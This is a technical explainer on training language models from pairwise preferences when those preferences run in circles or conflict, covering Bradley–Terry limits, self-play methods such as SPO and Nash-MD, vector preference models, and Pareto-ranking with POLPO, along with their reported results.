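Graded preferences, plain verdicts and most rankings usually end up as one score per response. GOPO turns ranks into advantages, ArenaRL turns a tournament into rewards, and a pairwise judge's verdicts become win rates. One score may not capture everything that comparisons express, so these methods may lose some of the benefit of comparing responses when they convert the results into scores. How much they lose depends on where the scores come from.

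Ranks taken from a reward model's scores, as in GOPO, keep all of the model's ordering mistakes.

A group win rate from a pairwise judge is also one number, but it depends on the other responses the policy produced, so the same response can get a high reward early in training and a low one later.

A policy trained with a pairwise loss still assigns each response one probability, even though the loss never assigns a response its own reward. In DPO, the log-probability ratio acts as a Bradley–Terry score and has the same restrictions. IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption, but its optimum on a fixed dataset still depends only on one fixed number for each response, which is how often it beats the dataset's responses on average.

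### A circle that no fixed score can describe

Take three new responses. Judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. If annotators compare every pair equally often, setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives, for each response $i$,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response $i$ if it meets each rival once, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. Here every response gets $0.7 + 0.3 = 1$ win. Equal scores predict $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so they satisfy all three equations, and they are the only solution up to adding a constant to every score. The best Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts 50% for every pair and is wrong about all three, however much data it is fitted to.

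Win rates, by contrast, depend on the policy. Suppose the policy produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and a response scores 50% against itself. C's win rate against the policy is then $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.58$. The table shows how the win rates change with the policy.

| Policy's shares of A, B and C | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
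| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 50% | 42% | 58% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 58% | 50% | 42% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 42% | 58% | 50% |

The response with the highest win rate changes depending on which response is common, and no fixed score can reproduce that. If the policy wrote only A, the win rates of B and C would be 30% and 70%, the rates at which judges prefer them to A. The changing win rates can therefore reveal the whole table of preferences during training, even though each update uses one number per response.

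Retraining a reward model on the policy's own responses can have a similar effect. If A made up 60% of the responses and B and C 20% each, most comparisons would involve A, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores would be 0.33 for C, 0 for A and −0.33 for B, the same order as the win rates. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats this dependence on the data as a drawback, because the reward model goes out of date whenever the policy changes. An ideal pairwise model wouldn't go out of date in this way, since its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often that pair appeared in training. If preferences fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the shares wouldn't affect the scores either.

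### Playing against the current policy

Game theory provides a target that exists even when preferences run in a circle. Two players each choose a policy, and the player whose response the judge prefers wins. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by switching to another policy. In this game, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy. For the circle of A, B and C, that policy produces each response equally often. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call this policy the *minimax winner*.

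Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single policy can find the minimax winner by playing against itself. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several responses, asks a judge to compare them, and uses each one's win rate as its reward. For language models, the idealised update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, w_t(x,y)}, \qquad w_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

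This is the reweighting from REBEL's exact solution, with a win rate in place of the score. Pref-GRPO's reward is an estimate of that win rate from a small sample.

The convergence guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all rounds. With a standard choice of update, the gap between this average and the minimax winner shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, or roughly like $1/T$ if one response clearly beats all the others.

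The final policy can behave much worse. In the circle, C gains when A is common, then B gains on C, and then A gains on B. Let $u$ be the equal mixture, which wins exactly half the time against any policy. One update changes the KL divergence of the policy from $u$ by

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,\pi_t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[e^{\eta\, w_t(y)}\big] - \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

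The policy's average win rate against itself is also one half, so by Jensen's inequality the right side is never negative. Every update moves the policy further from the equilibrium unless all three win rates are equal. The policy spirals outwards, and only its average over time converges.

Using that average with a language model would mean keeping every checkpoint and choosing one at random for each response. Swamy and colleagues note that a variant called optimistic mirror descent makes the final policy converge. The practical version of SPO returns the policy that does best on validation data.

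REBEL has a similar extension. Gao and colleagues sample a third response, $y''$, from the current policy and use it as a common opponent. With $\ell(y, y'') = 2P(y \succ y'' \mid x) - 1$, the regression target changes from $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ to

$$\ell(y, y'') - \ell(y', y'').$$

When the policy's shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, this target averages $2 \times (0.58 - 0.42) = 0.32$ for C against B. With $\eta = 0.5$, the policy should raise the log-odds of C against B by 0.16. The target changes sign once C is common enough. Gao and colleagues use SPO's theory to extend their guarantee to this version, where the goal is an approximate minimax winner. But their main experiments use ordinary reward scores.

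### A guarantee for the final policy

Munos and colleagues stop the circling by changing the opponent. In their method, Nash-MD, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy:

$$\tilde{\pi}_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1 - \eta\tau}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde{\pi}_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, P(y \,\succ\, \tilde{\pi}_t)}.$$

The target is the equilibrium of a modified game in which each player pays a KL penalty with weight $\tau$ for moving away from the reference policy. This equilibrium, $\pi^{*}_{\tau}$, is unique. With a step size that shrinks over time, the final policy itself converges to it:

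$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}_{\tau}\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after about 8,000 updates, and halving $\tau$ quadruples the number of updates required. The proof assumes exact preferences and a separate probability for every response. Language-model training instead uses gradient steps on a shared network, so the theorem is a reason to try the method but doesn't predict how it will perform.

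Munos and colleagues tested their methods on TL;DR summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. A policy trained against a mixture of itself and the reference policy (the starting model), with 12.5% of the weight on the reference, beat one trained by pure self-play 59% of the time. Training against the reference policy alone did much worse. The 12.5% version also beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time, but Munos and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because the baseline used a reward model while their methods used a pairwise model, and the two models may have differed in quality.

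### Giving each response a vector

Pairwise models can represent circles, but comparing every pair gets expensive as the group grows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead read each response once and assign it a vector. In two dimensions, their general preference model gives the log-odds that a judge prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ as

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = v_{i1}v_{j2} - v_{i2}v_{j1} = \|v_i\|\,\|v_j\| \sin\theta_{ij},$$

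where $\theta_{ij}$ is the anticlockwise angle from $v_i$ to $v_j$. Three vectors of length 0.99, spaced 120° apart, give log-odds of 0.85 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which is the 70% circle. If every vector has the form $(r, 1)$, the formula reduces to $r_i - r_j$ and the model is Bradley–Terry. With enough dimensions, vectors can represent any consistent table of log-odds, where "consistent" only means that reversing a pair reverses the sign.

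General Preference Optimization, the accompanying algorithm, again gives each response one number when it trains the policy. It averages the response's log-odds against the other sampled responses and regresses the policy's log-probability ratio on that average. That number changes as the policy changes, and the convergence theorem again applies to the average policy.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a weakness of the vectors. Suppose a fourth response beats A, B and C. In two dimensions, all three vectors would have to lie within 180° anticlockwise of the new one, which is impossible because they are spread around the full circle. Extra dimensions solve this case, but for any fixed number of dimensions some circle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward difference to the vector term:

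$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = r_i - r_j + v_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

where $W$ is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when the responses swap places. A high enough $r$ now lets one response beat every member of any circle.

### How often preferences run in circles

A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when each annotator's ranking is consistent, a reward model can match the group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences are not circular.

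If each person ranks A, B and C consistently, their ranking can agree with at most two of the verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three majorities can average at most 66.7%. The 70% circle would therefore require some people whose own preferences are circular. According to Munos and colleagues, whether such people exist is a long-standing research question.

Gao and colleagues cite annotators' frequent disagreement as a sign of intransitivity, but this is weak evidence because the Bradley–Terry model also predicts frequent disagreement when scores are close.

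Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured circles more directly in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had language-model judges compare three models' answers to the same instructions and averaged the verdicts over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a circle on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure was 21% to 23%, only slightly below the 25% expected if each verdict were a coin flip.

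Both judges are now several generations old. For long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circular preferences in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

These rates don't measure how strong the circles are. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A only 52% of the time each, equal scores imply 50% for each pair and are off by only two percentage points. GPT-4-Turbo's circles are concentrated among similar models, which suggests that many are this weak. Xu and colleagues also found that position bias contributed to the circles. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and both orders, no three of the 20 models they compared formed a circle.

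Other circular preferences may come from a judge that switches between criteria. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's choices can look incoherent because repeated samples mix several consistent orderings. In that case, a developer might do better to specify the criterion than to train towards a compromise between several.

### Tests against scalar rewards

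Methods that allow for circular preferences easily outperform those that don't when researchers build such preferences into the task. Swamy and colleagues combined three groups with conflicting rankings of three options. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while training on a reward model usually settled on a single option. Zhang and colleagues built circular preferences from UltraFeedback by choosing winners on different criteria, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for another. Their vector model predicted 100% of the verdicts correctly, whereas the Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. A fixed ranking can get at most two in three verdicts right on such data.

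Swamy and colleagues also tested SPO on simulated robots, though not on language models, with preferences computed from a known reward. With clean labels, it learned at least as efficiently as a method that kept retraining a reward model. When they flipped some labels at random, it did noticeably worse on several tasks. A reward model averages over many noisy labels, whereas SPO used the labels directly.

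The gains on ordinary language tasks are much smaller. Huang and colleagues trained three kinds of preference model on the same set of about 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best of four responses in most questions. The table gives each model's average accuracy with its best number of dimensions.

| Preference model | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
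|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid's lead is modest. When the researchers removed individual components from the Llama version, its accuracy ranged from 69.98% to 71.25%, so some simplified versions beat the full model. They also emphasise the hybrid's lead on questions with several acceptable answers, where it scored 74.51% against 73.53%. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the lead is probably one question.

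Better accuracy here isn't evidence of circular preferences either, because a scalar score could in principle pick the best of four responses every time. The extra vectors may help by making the model easier to train or giving it more capacity. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the vectors must average to zero if they capture a purely circular component. The vectors in their Gemma model didn't, so they probably capture some of the ordinary ranking as well.

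Results for trained policies are mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with Bradley–Terry in 12 settings that varied the algorithm, the size of the preference model and the training iteration. Policies trained with their model had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12 settings, but a lower length-corrected win rate in 10. In one of the final iterations the responses were 65% longer, so length probably accounts for much of the apparent improvement.

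Huang and colleagues report a clearer gain. They used SPPO, a language-model method with essentially the same update as SPO, and their own variant, DSPPO. On Arena-Hard, a policy trained with the hybrid model and DSPPO had a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for SPPO with Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for SPPO with the general preference model. With a larger policy, Gemma-2-9B, the hybrid model and DSPPO had a length-corrected win rate of 52.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.8% for Bradley–Terry.

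DSPPO emphasises the scalar part of the preference model. At iteration $t$ it multiplies the reward difference by $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the circular term by $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$. The circular term has no weight in the first iteration, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third and final one. DSPPO gave the best result, but it relied mostly on the scalar reward, so that result is weak evidence that circular preferences matter.

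### When a score overrules the majority

Scoring each response with a single number can contradict the majority's preferences even when those preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, the same 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C.

The *Borda count*, a voting rule, gives a response one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Averaged over the annotators, A gets $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$ points, B gets $0.4 + 1 = 1.4$ and C gets 0.4. B wins, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

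Bradley–Terry scores also rank responses by Borda count when annotators compare every pair equally often, because the equation for the best fit sets an increasing function of each response's score equal to its Borda count. In this example, B's fitted score is 0.31 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. A group win rate is a Borda count over the sampled responses, so it also favours B if the group contains one of each response.

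The result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the policy stops producing C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. A is the minimax winner with or without C because it beats every rival, but then 40% of people always get the response they like least. With B, everyone gets their first or second choice. Developers who pool annotators' labels are choosing a voting rule, even if they don't mean to. Lambert cites Arrow's theorem, which says that no voting rule can meet a few basic fairness criteria at once.

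Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium represents diverse preferences better than a reward model does. In their example, three groups each care about one pair of responses, and together they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by about two to one. If the group that favours C over A makes up 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, A gets the highest reward, so a policy that maximises reward produces only A. The equilibrium policy produces all three in nearly equal shares, which change only slightly as the groups change size.

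The contrast is so sharp because the reward-maximising policy has no KL penalty. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores span only 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that makes all three responses equally likely, the RLHF optimum would be about 37% A, 33% B and 30% C. A reward model does lose the groups' conflicting preferences, but the policy collapses onto one response only if the penalty is very weak or the optimiser amplifies tiny score differences, as GRPO does.

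### Leaving some responses unranked

Different requirements, like different people, can favour different responses. A program may pass one test and fail another, and adding up the passes forces a choice between programs that fail different tests. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) avoid that choice in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. Their method, POLPO, ranks one response above another only if the first *Pareto dominates* the second, meaning that it passes every check the second passes and at least one more.

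| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 67% |
| 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass | 33% |
| 3 | Pass | Fail | Fail | 33% |

Program 1 dominates program 3, but program 2 can't be ranked against either. A reward for passing every test would give all three programs zero, so GRPO would learn nothing from them. A reward for the share of tests passed would rank program 1 above both program 3 and program 2, although only program 2 passes the third test.

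POLPO uses DPO's implicit rewards as scores in the Plackett–Luce model and maximises the total probability of all rankings that agree with the known comparisons. Three rankings put program 1 above program 3. When their probabilities are added, program 2's score cancels and the sum is $\sigma(\hat{r}_1 - \hat{r}_3)$, which is DPO's probability for that pair. Each program still has a number inside the model, but training doesn't have to treat incomparable programs as equal or put them in a made-up order.

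In one experiment, a small policy had to assemble a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each of 60 inputs was a separate check. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples in every run. GRPO, using the share of checks passed as its reward, reached that level within 512,000 samples in only 7 of 15 runs. Partway through training with the numbers 3 and 11, GRPO's programs passed 98% of checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of passing the check for 33, a multiple of both, and the average score did not reveal this failure.

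The gains were smaller with language models. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, POLPO solved 44.7% with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, while GRPO trained on the share of tests passed solved 42.5%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, POLPO solved 67.9% and GRPO 66.6%. On IFM5, where responses must obey up to five instructions, POLPO satisfied all of them 61.3% of the time and GRPO 57.1%. Plain DPO trained on every pair with a dominant response reached 61.0%, so the gain here came almost entirely from the choice of comparisons.

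POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no response dominates another, and such groups become more likely as the number of requirements grows. If two responses each have an independent 50% chance of passing each check, one dominates the other 59% of the time with three checks, 11% with ten and 0.6% with twenty. Dominance is more common than this when checks tend to pass or fail together, as real ones often do, and rarer when requirements conflict.

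### Whether any response is good enough

Reward differences and Bradley–Terry scores do not show whether any response is acceptable. In the running example with scores of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and −0.5, all four responses might be excellent, or all four might contain the same dangerous error. The comparisons could be identical in both cases, and GRPO would make A more likely in either. A minimax winner can also be unacceptable, because a policy can win at least half its comparisons when every available response is bad. Pareto comparisons also treat a group of responses that all pass every check the same as a group that all fail every check, although the check results differ.

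Judging a response on its own can indicate how good it is, which a comparison alone does not. Lambert distinguishes a *rating*, such as 4 out of 5 for a single response, from a ranking, which only compares responses. Developers usually keep ratings as side information, but a method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization trains directly on the simplest kind, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings still need a shared standard, since one annotator's 4 may be another's 3.

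Developers could also include a fixed option, such as a polite refusal, in the comparisons for every prompt. Suppose the refusal scores 2.0 in the running example. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would prefer it to A 69% of the time and to the other responses even more often, so the policy should decline to answer. Without the refusal in the comparisons, training would have favoured A.
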